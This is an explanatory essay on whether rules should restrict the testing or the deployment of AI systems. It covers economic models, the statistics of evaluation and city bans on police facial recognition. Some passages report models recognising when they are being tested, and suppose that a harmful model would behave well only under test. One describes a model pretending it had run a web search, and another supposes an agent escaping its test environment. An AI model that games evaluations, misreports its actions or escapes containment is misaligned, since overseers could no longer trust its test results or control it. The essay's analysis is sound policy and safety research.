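# Restricting the testing of AI systems and restricting their deployment

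## Testing rules, deployment rules and what each can measure

Governments can restrict the testing of a new technology or its deployment. A testing restriction forbids or limits trials, evaluations or testers' access to a product. A deployment restriction forbids or limits use, sale or release, but leaves people free to test. Under medicines law, a familiar deployment restriction, a company may give an unapproved drug to volunteers in a trial but may not sell it. Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) include both kinds, and some block testing only as a side effect of forbidding something else. The choice between them matters because developers and regulators learn most of what they know about a system's safety by running it, and most of the people a faulty system can hurt encounter it only after release.

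Testing means running a system to learn how it behaves, before or apart from its ordinary use. Deployment means putting a system to its intended use, whether by selling it, releasing it to the public or using it oneself.

### Where testing stops and deployment starts

These definitions depend on why a system is being used, which is hard for outsiders to tell. If a shop lets an AI system answer real customers' complaints for six weeks to find out how well it copes, the shop is running a test, but the results also affect whether those customers get refunds. A "beta" release, in which a developer offers unfinished software to the public and asks for reports of faults, combines testing and real use in the same way on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, class a small beta test with other evaluations that inform the decision to release,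 though a beta user who acts on a bad answer is still using the system as a product. For agentic systems, meaning AI that plans and acts through software tools with little supervision, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats "testing and deployment" as one stage, in which developers check the system against its specifications and release it.

A company's own use of its model is even harder to classify as testing or deployment. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) use the term "internal deployment" for a system that is working and producing value, but only inside the organisation that built it. They separate this from development, where the tool is not yet operational. The risks can exceed those of a public release. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let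 a model write code on company servers or launch the training of other models. Outsiders see none of this, because there are no customers who might complain or reviewers who might publish their findings. A developer whose engineers have worked with a new model for a month can describe that month as research, and Kwon and Casper find the boundary between exempt research and operational use unclear in recent American and European rules. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments for and against reading the EU's main AI law as covering such use. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that agents that keep learning while they work would make things worse, because a safety test done before release may no longer describe the system a few months later.

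Field trials, which are tests on real roads, real people or live data, fall between lab testing and deployment. Lawmakers who need a line between testing and deployment can regulate these trials separately. California issues different permits for testing autonomous vehicles and for deploying them, and the EU AI Act has a category called "testing in real-world conditions".

With those borderline cases set aside, a rule-maker has four options.

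| | Deployment allowed | Deployment forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing allowed** | Ordinary office software | A new medicine during clinical trials |
| **Testing forbidden** | Image generators that testers may not probe for child abuse imagery | City police facial recognition under a ban that covers trials |

Few legislatures would choose the bottom-left cell on purpose. It arises when the law forbids an act that a tester has to commit, such as producing an illegal image to see whether a generator will make one, or when a company sells a product under terms that forbid outsiders to test it. Each cell describes one rule in one place. The restricted activity may move to another city, agency or legal category that the rule does not cover, which is called displacement.

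US courts may treat restrictions on testing AI systems differently from restrictions on deploying them. American judges are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before it happens. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic" prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government can show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A licence for releasing models would be an "administrative" restraint, which courts would probably accept if it came with clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and the burden of proof on the government. The argument about research concerns publication, so it applies better to a rule against reporting test results than to a rule against running the tests, which is further from speech. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training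 large AI systems*, a commentary on a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, also argues that the First Amendment protects training a model on lawfully gathered data, but concedes that nobody has tried this argument in court. These are all predictions, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

### The ladder of tests

Tests progress roughly from the laboratory to simulation, then field trials, then monitored use. With each step, cost and exposure tend to rise, and the tester can usually learn more.

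In the laboratory, testers control the conditions and can repeat them. They ask the system a fixed set of questions or red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. This is the cheapest way to learn whether a system has a particular dangerous ability or a known fault, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the fault will occur in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, so a score for the model alone may be inaccurate once a company adds tools and other software.

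AI models can often tell a test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked the model GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary traffic. When asked, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. Unprompted reasoning about being evaluated was rarer, appearing in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs in tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and in 0.018% of real traffic. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, laboratory results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

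Simulation narrows that gap by copying the conditions of use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Because the conversations are a fair sample of ordinary traffic, the share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release. They checked such forecasts against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Among types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. In the cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual hard-prompt tests, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. The simulation would also have caught an unanticipated fault, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as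 if it had run a search. Its worst miss involved the same fault in a later model, for which it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real figure was 35.2.

This kind of simulation depends on earlier deployment. A developer that had never released anything would have no conversations to replay and would have to use someone else's. Williams and colleagues tried that with WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their transcripts. The forecasts were usable but less accurate, off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data.

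A replay ends with the system's reply, so finding out what a person does next requires a field trial. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), field testing can reveal what content people encountered, whether it did good or harm, how often and for whom. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a small pilot in which NIST tried this. Five organisations submitted seven applications for tasks such as planning a meal or a journey, and each application underwent scripted prompts, red-teaming and sessions with ordinary users.

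NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, and each had its worst score on a different kind of test. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, the travel planner scored 0.72 on scripted prompts, 2.88 under red-teaming and 2.36 with ordinary users. The meal planner scored worst on scripted prompts, with 6.30 compared to 2.80 with users. A third application, meant to discuss television series without spoiling the plot, scored worst with ordinary users. Some of the difference comes from the users' own questionnaires, which a scripted test cannot include, but the pattern for the travel and meal planners remains when only the ratings by NIST's assessors are counted. The scripts had eight prompts or fewer and the users worked on set tasks, so these scores illustrate the problem but cannot show how large it is.

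The final stage, monitored use, involves enough queries to expose rare failures and lasts long enough for slow harms to appear and for users to find purposes that no tester imagined. Jones and colleagues note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Deployment supplies this evidence only if someone records the failures, a practice called post-market monitoring when the product is already on sale. Bengio and colleagues report that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring for general-purpose AI makes it hard to tell how well current safety practices work.

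### What a clean record can prove

A short calculation shows why numbers matter so much. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

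p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Suppose a manufacturer tests the blade brake on 600 lawnmowers, once each, and every brake works. The bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. If the company then sells 100,000 mowers, the bound allows for up to 500 with a bad brake. The company would need 30,000 clean tests to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

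Quigley, Revie and Dawson stress in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that the upper bound is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. They propose 2/(5n) as an estimate of the actual risk when no event has occurred, or about 67 bad brakes in 100,000 for the mowers. Drug regulators nonetheless want the upper bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes the rule of three as the required way to calculate it for a side effect that no trial patient suffered.

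The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the use that follows. Trials on 600 dry lawns are weak evidence about wet ones, and a thousand prompts that a model recognises as a test may be weak evidence about its conduct elsewhere. Bounding the rate of a rare disaster also takes a very large number of trials. Williams and colleagues give the case of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing it, and it would take 30 million conversations without a failure to lower the bound to that rate.

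Jones and colleagues offer a partial way around this for language models. They estimate the probability that each query will produce a bad answer, which may be tiny but is seldom zero, rather than only recording whether it did. They then project how the highest of these probabilities will grow as queries accumulate. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method relies on the ten riskiest queries in the sample and assumes that later users ask the same sort of thing as the testers did. It also needs test results to extrapolate from, because with no trials, any failure rate up to 100% remains possible.

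### The claim and three objections

This gives some support to critics of testing bans, who could argue that banning testing leaves systems less safe than banning deployment. If only deployment is banned, developers and outsiders can keep finding faults while few people are exposed to them. People are still exposed if only testing is banned, and the faults are then discovered through the injuries they cause, if anyone records them.

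"Less safe," however, could mean that a system does more total harm or that it is more likely to fail when it reaches the public. Total harm is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the amount of use. A deployment ban that holds keeps use near zero, so it protects people even from a terrible system, whether or not anyone tests it. The claim is strongest in the second sense. Even there, a deployment ban has a drawback, because it removes the real traffic that makes simulation accurate.

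One objection is that the test can itself cause harm. Tests of an AI agent are most realistic on live systems, but Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model could leak sensitive information or make damaging changes there, which are the harms the test is meant to forecast. CFG adds that the risk can arise before testing begins. A developer may build a dangerous model on purpose to study it, and thieves may steal it or staff may release it by accident. CFG cites the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model. The objection is serious where one failure could be catastrophic, but much weaker against a scripted test of a meal planner. It therefore seems to justify limits on particular tests, or conditions on how people run them, more readily than a general ban.

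Opponents may also object to trials because they can lead to adoption. An agency that has run a pilot has bought the equipment, trained its staff and got used to the supplier, and the pilot will continue unless someone decides to end it. If pilots usually become permanent in this way, a rule that allows testing but forbids deployment is unstable, and banning testing may be the only lasting way to prevent deployment. Whether they usually do is an empirical question, and announcing a fixed end date and a pass mark beforehand would make it harder for a pilot to become permanent by default.

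The last objection is to the use itself, however well the system works. A lower error rate will not reassure someone who does not want cameras to identify passers-by in the street, and that person may reasonably find an accurate system more threatening. For them, a testing ban gives up nothing of value, provided the use stops. If it continues in another city or under another agency, the system's errors will still affect people, but nobody will have counted those errors.

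## Economic models of learning about harm before and after release

Since 2023, several economists have modelled the choice between testing an AI system and releasing it as ways to learn about its harms. Their models are small enough to work through by hand. They lead to opposite conclusions about whether a cautious government should hurry or delay the release of AI, mostly because they differ on where knowledge of harm comes from.

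### Learning by use and learning in the lab

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents the simplest of these models. A government, or "planner", decides how widely people may use an AI system in each of two periods. The adoption rate x runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full use for one period brings a benefit b. If the system is harmful, full use also does damage d, which is larger than b, so a planner who knew of the harm would stop the use. At the start nobody knows whether the system is harmful, and the planner puts the probability of harm at μ. The planner multiplies second-period values by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

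A planner who could never learn anything would release the system only if b exceeded the expected damage μd, that is, if μ were below b/d.

Gans considers two ways of learning. With "learning by doing", harm shows only if people adopt the system, and the chance that a harmful system reveals itself in the first period equals x. Releasing it to half the public gives an even chance of finding out, and releasing it to everyone settles the matter. With "lab learning", a test finds the harm with probability λ whether or not anyone has adopted the system. Neither method gives false alarms, and a period without bad news makes the planner more confident. By Bayes' rule, a clean lab test lowers the probability of harm from μ to

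μ(1 − λ) / [μ(1 − λ) + (1 − μ)].

Suppose a system has a 30% prior probability of being harmful, and a test catches half of harmful systems and never flags a safe one. The probability that a system is harmful after passing the test is then 0.15/0.85, or about 18%.

Now suppose that the law forbids testing, but the planner can withdraw a system after release. Releasing it to everyone is worth b − μd in the first period. With probability μ the harm comes to light and the planner withdraws the system, so the second period is worth nothing. With probability 1 − μ the system is safe and brings b again, discounted by δ. The total is

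b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

This is at least zero when (1 + δ)b ≥ μ(d + δb), so release is worthwhile if

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

Gans's January 2024 draft gives the denominator as d − δb, but the draft's own payoff implies d + δb. If b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the correct threshold is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39, while the printed version gives 0.61. A planner who used the printed version with a prior of 0.5 would release a system with an expected value of −0.55.

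With the same numbers, b/d is 0.25, so a planner whose prior probability of harm is between 0.25 and 0.39 should release the system even though its expected value in the first period is negative. The system is more likely to be safe than harmful at these priors, but the possible damage outweighs the likely benefit. Release is still the better choice because what the planner learns is worth more than the expected loss. This is Gans's argument against pausing AI adoption, and it depends on people being able to learn about the harm only through use and on the planner being able to undo the release.

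### What a test is worth

Take a prior of 0.3, inside that range. Immediate release is worth 1 − 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.43. If the planner instead keeps the system off the market for one period while a perfect test runs, and releases it only if the test finds no harm, the first period is worth nothing and the second is worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Forbidding both testing and release is worth 0. The ranking changes with the prior:

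| Policy (b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9) | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once, withdraw if harmful | 0.92 | 0.43 | −0.55 |
| Release to everyone at once, no withdrawal possible | 0.38 | −0.38 | −1.90 |
| Perfect test first, then release if no harm found | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| No test and no release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the prior probability of harm is 0.2, the expected benefits of releasing the system immediately outweigh the expected harms, and waiting for the test loses a period of benefits. If it is 0.5, the expected harms of immediate release outweigh the benefits, even if the planner can reverse the release. A planner who is not allowed to test would then have to forbid release as well, and would lose the expected net benefit of 0.45 that testing first would have provided.

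The result of 0.63 assumes that the ban on deployment is temporary. If the ban is permanent, the test doesn't change any decision, so the result is 0 no matter how much anyone learns. Testing under a permanent ban has value only for reasons outside the model, such as people elsewhere using the system anyway.

Real tests miss things. With a prior of 0.3, a test that catches harm with probability λ lets through a share 0.3(1 − λ) of harmful systems, each of which costs a net 3 in the second period. Testing first is then worth

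0.9 × [0.7 − 0.9(1 − λ)] = 0.81λ − 0.18.

This exceeds the 0.43 from immediate release only if λ is above 0.61/0.81, or about 0.75. If λ is below about 0.22, a clean result is too weak to justify release.

That comparison assumes, in favor of immediate release, that full use always exposes a harmful system by the end of the first period. Post-market monitoring may well miss some harms. If it catches a harmful system with probability r, immediate release is worth 0.81r − 0.38, which is negative unless r is at least 0.47. A test that is as likely as monitoring to catch a harmful system beats immediate release by 0.2, the expected first-period loss. In this example, immediate release is therefore better than testing first only if use is at least about 25 percentage points more likely than a test to reveal the harm.

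Gans argues that lab results carry over well when the process under study works the same way outside the lab, as with drugs and building codes, but badly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A school could test whether a chatbot writes passable essays, but not how students' motivation would change once everyone had one, or whether new ways of learning would eventually make up for any loss. A social media algorithm could look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave when millions use it.

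Reducing the damage partly substitutes for testing. If better safeguards halved d to 2 in the example, immediate release would be worth 1.03, while a perfect test followed by release would still be worth 0.63.

### When nobody can undo a release

The case for learning by use is much weaker if release is permanent. A government cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded, and schools that have rebuilt their courses around a chatbot may find it hard to stop using it. In Gans's irreversible case, second-period use cannot fall below first-period use. Full release at a prior of 0.3 is then worth 1.9 × (1 − 1.2), or −0.38.

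A partial release does better, because it gives some chance of discovering harm while committing fewer people to a harmful system. But even the best partial release, to about 38% of users, is worth −0.07, so without a test the planner should release nothing. A formula in Gans's draft gives a release to about a third of users at these numbers, which is also worth about −0.07. A somewhat less worried planner, with a prior between 0.25 and about 0.29, would gain from a partial release even though it is permanent, so Gans's qualitative point that pessimists may want to adopt a little to learn holds over a narrow range. A perfect test followed by release is still worth 0.63.

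In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) recommend delaying adoption of a new technology because it may be irreversible. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, each sector that has already switched has some chance of being unable to switch back. A sector should therefore adopt the new technology once the immediate gain outweighs the risk of being stuck with it in a disaster, and the sectors that would suffer least should adopt first.

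Learning in this model comes from the passage of time, because each year without a disaster lowers the probability that there will be one. In the model's numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the adopting sectors would be stuck with the technology. The odds shrink by about 5% a year, so the probability is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. It takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster progress calls for faster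 adoption.

Private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's remedies include taxes that vary by sector and a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors adopt freely while the others wait until a set date. This sandbox restricts deployment in some sectors and involves no testing.

The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on the assumed numbers, some of which come from surveys of opinion. A more basic difficulty is that, in the model, the speed of learning does not depend on how many sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible as long as somebody is running the systems and looking for misuses. If the law forbade testing as well as use, little evidence would arrive, the probability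 of disaster would stay near 20%, and there would be no reason to expect a better-informed decision later. Their argument therefore supports delaying deployment only if testing continues in the meantime. They leave deliberate experiments, such as adopting the technology in a few sectors to learn about it, to future work.

### A developer who knows more than the regulator

In Gans's model, the planner sees every result. In practice, the developer usually sees results first and may have no reason to share them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume that the developer learns privately as it develops a technology, and that the regulator doesn't know how much the developer can learn or how quickly. The regulator therefore chooses the rule with the best worst-case outcome across all possible learning processes.

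Under that rule, the developer pays a fixed fee at the start and no tax on further development up to a quota. Once it reaches the quota, it must stop, whatever it claims to have learned.

A tax that rose with each further step could make the developer stop when society would prefer it to continue. Without such a tax, the developer stops only in response to bad news. Since the developer is assumed to favour more development than the regulator does at any given level of risk, news bad enough to stop the developer would also persuade the regulator that it should stop.

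The quota deals with the opposite case, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the developer in the earlier example bears only half the damage. In a single period, it would go ahead at any probability of harm below 0.5, while society would want to stop above 0.25. So it continues if it privately believes the probability is 0.4, when society would want it to stop. Under many rules without a quota, the worst case is a long run without accidents that keeps the developer just confident enough to go on, and the losses to society can then grow without limit. A technology whose harms are rare and extreme could produce such a run.

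The regulator can change the quota, but only in response to what it has learned itself. In a November 2025 revision of *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an evolving quota of this kind is the only robust rule a regulator can carry out without committing to it in advance. A regulator with the expertise to run its own tests could therefore let development go further when the results are good, while one without that expertise would have to keep the original quota.

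Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to the regulatory sandboxes that financial regulators run, though Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds little empirical evidence that real sandboxes are good policy. The model is also less clearly about testing than the comparison suggests. The quantity that the quota limits can stand for research, the size of an AI model or how widely a product has spread, and it is irreversible in each case. The result supports letting people experiment up to a limit, but it cannot show whether that limit should apply to testing or to deployment.

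### Mandatory tests, liability and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer who chooses how novel an algorithm to build. More novel algorithms have less predictable effects on the public. Requiring a beta test on a very small group would reveal those effects, but the developer may still release the algorithm if the test shows serious harm, because most of the harm falls on other people. Requiring regulatory approval would stop that release, but developers would still have an incentive to build algorithms that are too risky.

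Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would solve both problems if they could always pay, but limited liability caps what a company can lose. Guerreiro and colleagues found that combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome even with a cap, if tests are cheap.

In their May 2026 revision, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a different conclusion because they let developers be more optimistic than the rest of society. Liability works badly on such developers. Suppose that society puts the probability of harm at 0.3, as before, and the developer puts it at 0.1. Even if the developer keeps the whole benefit and expects to pay for all the damage, it values immediate release at 1.41 and a perfect test followed by release at 0.81, so it skips the test. By society's estimate, testing first is worth 0.63 and immediate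 release only 0.43. The regulator could correct for this with a tax if it knew what the developer believed, but a developer would exaggerate its concern if it expected that to lower the tax.

The best policy in the 2026 model is mandatory testing followed by approval. When the uncertainty is large, the regulator allows a beta test with a limited number of users, then uses the result to decide whether to permit full release or order the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs. This policy replaces the earlier recommendation of testing plus liability, but perhaps not entirely, because the 2026 model begins with an algorithm that already exists and so does not address the 2023 worry about what developers choose to build. Liability may still be useful there.

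The model also gives a reason to restrict the size of tests. A beta test exposes users and the people around them to harm in proportion to the number of users, and a developer who ignores most of that harm will test on too many people, so the regulator sets a maximum. The maximum is never zero if the regulator can reverse the release and a test has no fixed cost, because the first few users provide the most information per person. If release is irreversible, a beta test has no value in this model, since the results come too late to change anything.

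Diminishing returns of this kind explain why Guerreiro and colleagues favour small trials when Gans's equations do not support them. In Gans's reversible case, the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to adoption, so the best choice is always to release to everyone or to no one. At a prior of 0.3, releasing to half the public is worth only about 0.13, compared with 0.43 for full release. Yet in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for general readers, Gans (2024) recommends "small-scale experiments" in place of a pause. That advice makes sense if the chance of discovering harm in a small group is more than proportional to the group's size. In the example, a trial with 5% of users that had a 90% chance of exposing a harmful system would be worth 0.54, more than full release.

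When a fault affects users one at a time, a small trial probably reveals more about it than the trial's share of users would suggest. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a thousand, 3,000 independent conversations have about a 95% chance of including a case, and a million more would add little. A trial with 5% of people may reveal almost nothing about harms that appear only when most people use a system, such as a change in how a whole school system teaches.

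### What the models leave out

In the lab-learning case, the test itself is free and harmless. If it instead caused expected harm c, a perfect test at a prior of 0.3 would be worth 0.63 − c. It would beat immediate release if c were below 0.2, and a ban on both testing and release if c were below 0.63. The test could therefore do a good deal of ordinary harm to volunteers and still be worthwhile, but a 1% chance of an accident 63 times as harmful as the system is beneficial in a period would cancel the whole gain. Guerreiro and colleagues count harm during the test, but in proportion to the number of test users. Accidents in testing AI agents need not follow that pattern, because a single agent that gets out of its test environment can harm people who never took part.

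All the models except Koh and Sanguanmoo's also assume that the regulator gets an honest result. Guerreiro and colleagues treat the outcome of the beta test as public, although the developer would normally run the test and write the report. If a company hid a quarter of the harms found by a perfect test, λ would in effect fall to 0.75, about the level at which testing first stops being better than immediate release. If it hid all of them, a regulator who believed the clean report would allow release at the original 30% risk, for an expected value of −0.18, and would have done better to forbid both testing and release.

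All of these models concern a single regulator. Gans notes that countries can learn from AI adoption elsewhere, so each is tempted to let the others take the risk, and too little is learned overall. The same reasoning applies to testing, since a country that bans it may lose little information if its neighbours test and publish their results, but a great deal if they ban it too.

Finally, λ in Gans's model does not depend on what the system does. This assumption is doubtful for advanced AI, because Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could label nearly all conventional test transcripts as tests. If a harmful system recognised an otherwise perfect test half the time and behaved well whenever it did, λ would be 0.5 and testing first would be worth about 0.23, roughly a third of its value with a perfect test.

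## City bans on facial recognition and the police trials that continued elsewhere

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored photographs and picks out likely matches. Police use it to search for a suspect from a still image, often days after a crime, or to scan a street live and alert officers when a passer-by resembles someone on a watchlist. From 2019 a number of American cities banned both uses, and San Francisco's ban also rules out trials. Meanwhile, police in London and South Wales tested live scanning on real crowds. The American bans probably prevented a good deal of use, but the use that continued despite them left almost no record of mistakes. The British trials produced much better figures on how such systems perform in a street, but did some harm to the people there.

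### What San Francisco's ban covers

San Francisco was the first American city to ban its own government from using facial recognition. The ban, a paragraph of the San Francisco Administrative Code that took effect in July 2019, forbids city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or information that comes from it. The paragraph has no exception for research. Police would have to obtain and use the software to run a trial, so the ban stops trials as well as routine searches. It would apparently rule out even a test on photographs of consenting officers, because the code defines the technology as any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person by face.

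A department that wants a surveillance tool other than facial recognition writes an impact report, a city committee holds a public hearing, and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, votes. Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, lets the police start using a new tool at once. They have a year to submit a policy for it and may keep using the tool after that unless the Board votes the policy down. In effect, the police can now run year-long trials that become permanent by default. Facial recognition is excluded because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter.

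The exceptions to San Francisco's ban are narrow. A city department may use a name obtained through face recognition if it did not request the name and logs the fact in an annual report. An amendment to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), passed that December, lets departments own devices with built-in face recognition if they cannot delete the feature and do not use it. It also shields the city from lawsuits over any violation that it corrects within 30 days of a complaint. The ban does not cover federally regulated parts of the airport and port, or private use, so shops and homeowners may still run cameras that recognise faces. MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start* describes private use as a harder problem for regulators. In Oregon, the City of Portland's *Code Change* bars private organisations from using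 the technology in places of public accommodation, such as shops.

TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition* reported that the city's police had run their own trial between 2013 and 2017 and were not using the technology when supervisors voted. Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use* quoted Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who predicted that the ban would leave the city "frozen in time with outdated technology". Castro was right at least about the department's own knowledge, because the software has improved a great deal since 2017 and the police cannot lawfully repeat the trial to measure the improvement.

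The ban forbids information from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". A lawyer could read this phrase as not covering a search that another town runs on its own software. The police department does not read it that way, but some of its officers asked other agencies for searches.

### Searches by other agencies

MacMillan (2024), who reviewed police documents for the Washington Post, found that San Francisco police asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches at least five times after the city's ban took effect. Two officers made the requests in 2020 and 2021 for robbery, assault and stabbing cases. Most went to an intelligence centre that several agencies share, and one went to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman conceded that the requests broke the ordinance, but the city did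 not penalise the department. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, also told MacMillan that officers circulated pictures of suspects to other agencies, which might run a search without being asked and send back a name. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

Austin, Texas, banned the use of facial recognition, and of information obtained from it, in June 2020. Its police later discovered that officers in Leander, a suburb 30 miles away, had access to Clearview AI, a search tool with billions of images from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander at least six explicit requests for searches. Leander supplied results in at least seven other cases, though it is unclear whether anyone had asked for them. Some of the searches appear to have found the suspect. At least two of the men identified were awaiting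 trial when MacMillan wrote. One of them says he is innocent, although prosecutors point to a matching tattoo and clothes.

A search may also become less reliable when another agency runs it. Clearview's chief executive warned customers that sharing results with untrained officers could lead to more mistakes, and Leander ran searches on behalf of such officers.

Police elsewhere said the bans allowed them to accept facial recognition results from outside sources. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) quotes a spokesman in Madison, Wisconsin, who said officers could use results from businesses. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, would accept results from other agencies but not from businesses, and the chief in nearby Northampton would accept them from either. In Pittsburgh, a council member warned before the 2020 vote that the ban was "window dressing"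 and that the city's police already ran facial recognition searches through the state of Pennsylvania.

Reporters obtained documents that record at least 18 facial recognition searches across San Francisco and Austin over several years. The true number may be higher, but 18 is probably far fewer than two big-city police forces would have run with their own software. On this evidence, the bans worked fairly well as restrictions on use.

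New Orleans had a looser rule, and police used facial recognition outside it on a much larger scale. A 2022 ordinance barred general surveillance of public places but let police search for particular suspects in violent crimes. They had to send a still image to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on any match, and report the searches to the city council. From early 2023, however, officers received live alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former policeman, which had more than 200 face-recognising cameras on bars and other buildings. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) traced dozens of arrests to the network, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. Over roughly the same period, searches that followed the ordinance helped in only one case that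 led to an arrest.

The city's top prosecutor compared the alerts to a tip from a neighbour looking out of a window. Sarah Whittington of the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana disagreed, telling Michigan Public (2025) that the local law did not allow live recognition from a third party. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, after the Post began requesting records, but Project NOLA's staff kept passing locations to officers by phone, text and email. By that summer, the council was considering an ordinance to authorise the system (Agaro, *Project Dystopia*, 2025).

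Nobody can give an error rate for any of these uses. Project NOLA claims at least 34 arrests, which the Post could not verify, and there is no list of people the cameras misidentified. Police included none of the cases in their required reports to the council. San Francisco's five searches without a match are too few to show much about the error rate. A system that wrongly named somebody in 45% of searches would still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing that record.

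Bans give officers another reason to keep facial recognition searches off the record, but they only partly explain the silence. MacMillan found that investigators rarely mention the technology in their reports even where it is lawful, because they treat a match as a lead and do not present it in court. Most of what Americans know about the harm comes from lawsuits and journalism. By 2025 reporters had counted at least eight wrongful arrests across the country, and six of the first seven people arrested were Black. The five requests came to light because San Francisco had to publish an annual surveillance report.

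### Trials on London's streets

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten "test deployments" of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, all during real policing operations. Fussey and Murray watched the last six from the control rooms and the street, and described them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019).

The software produced 42 alerts that could be analysed. Officers in the control room rejected 16 as not credible and sent colleagues to stop the people flagged in the other 26. Four disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22, and identity checks showed that the software had matched 14 of them incorrectly and eight correctly.

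People have calculated very different error rates from these numbers. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate, counting every alert except the eight verified matches as an error. Fussey and Murray are more careful, because nobody checked the 16 people whose matches officers rejected or the four who got away, and some of those alerts may have been right. Among the people officers checked, 64% of the matches were wrong. Reviewers of a similar trial in South Wales counted an alert as false when the operator rejected it, and by that method London's error rate would be 38%. Other evaluators divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, often thousands an hour, and get a tiny fraction of 1%.

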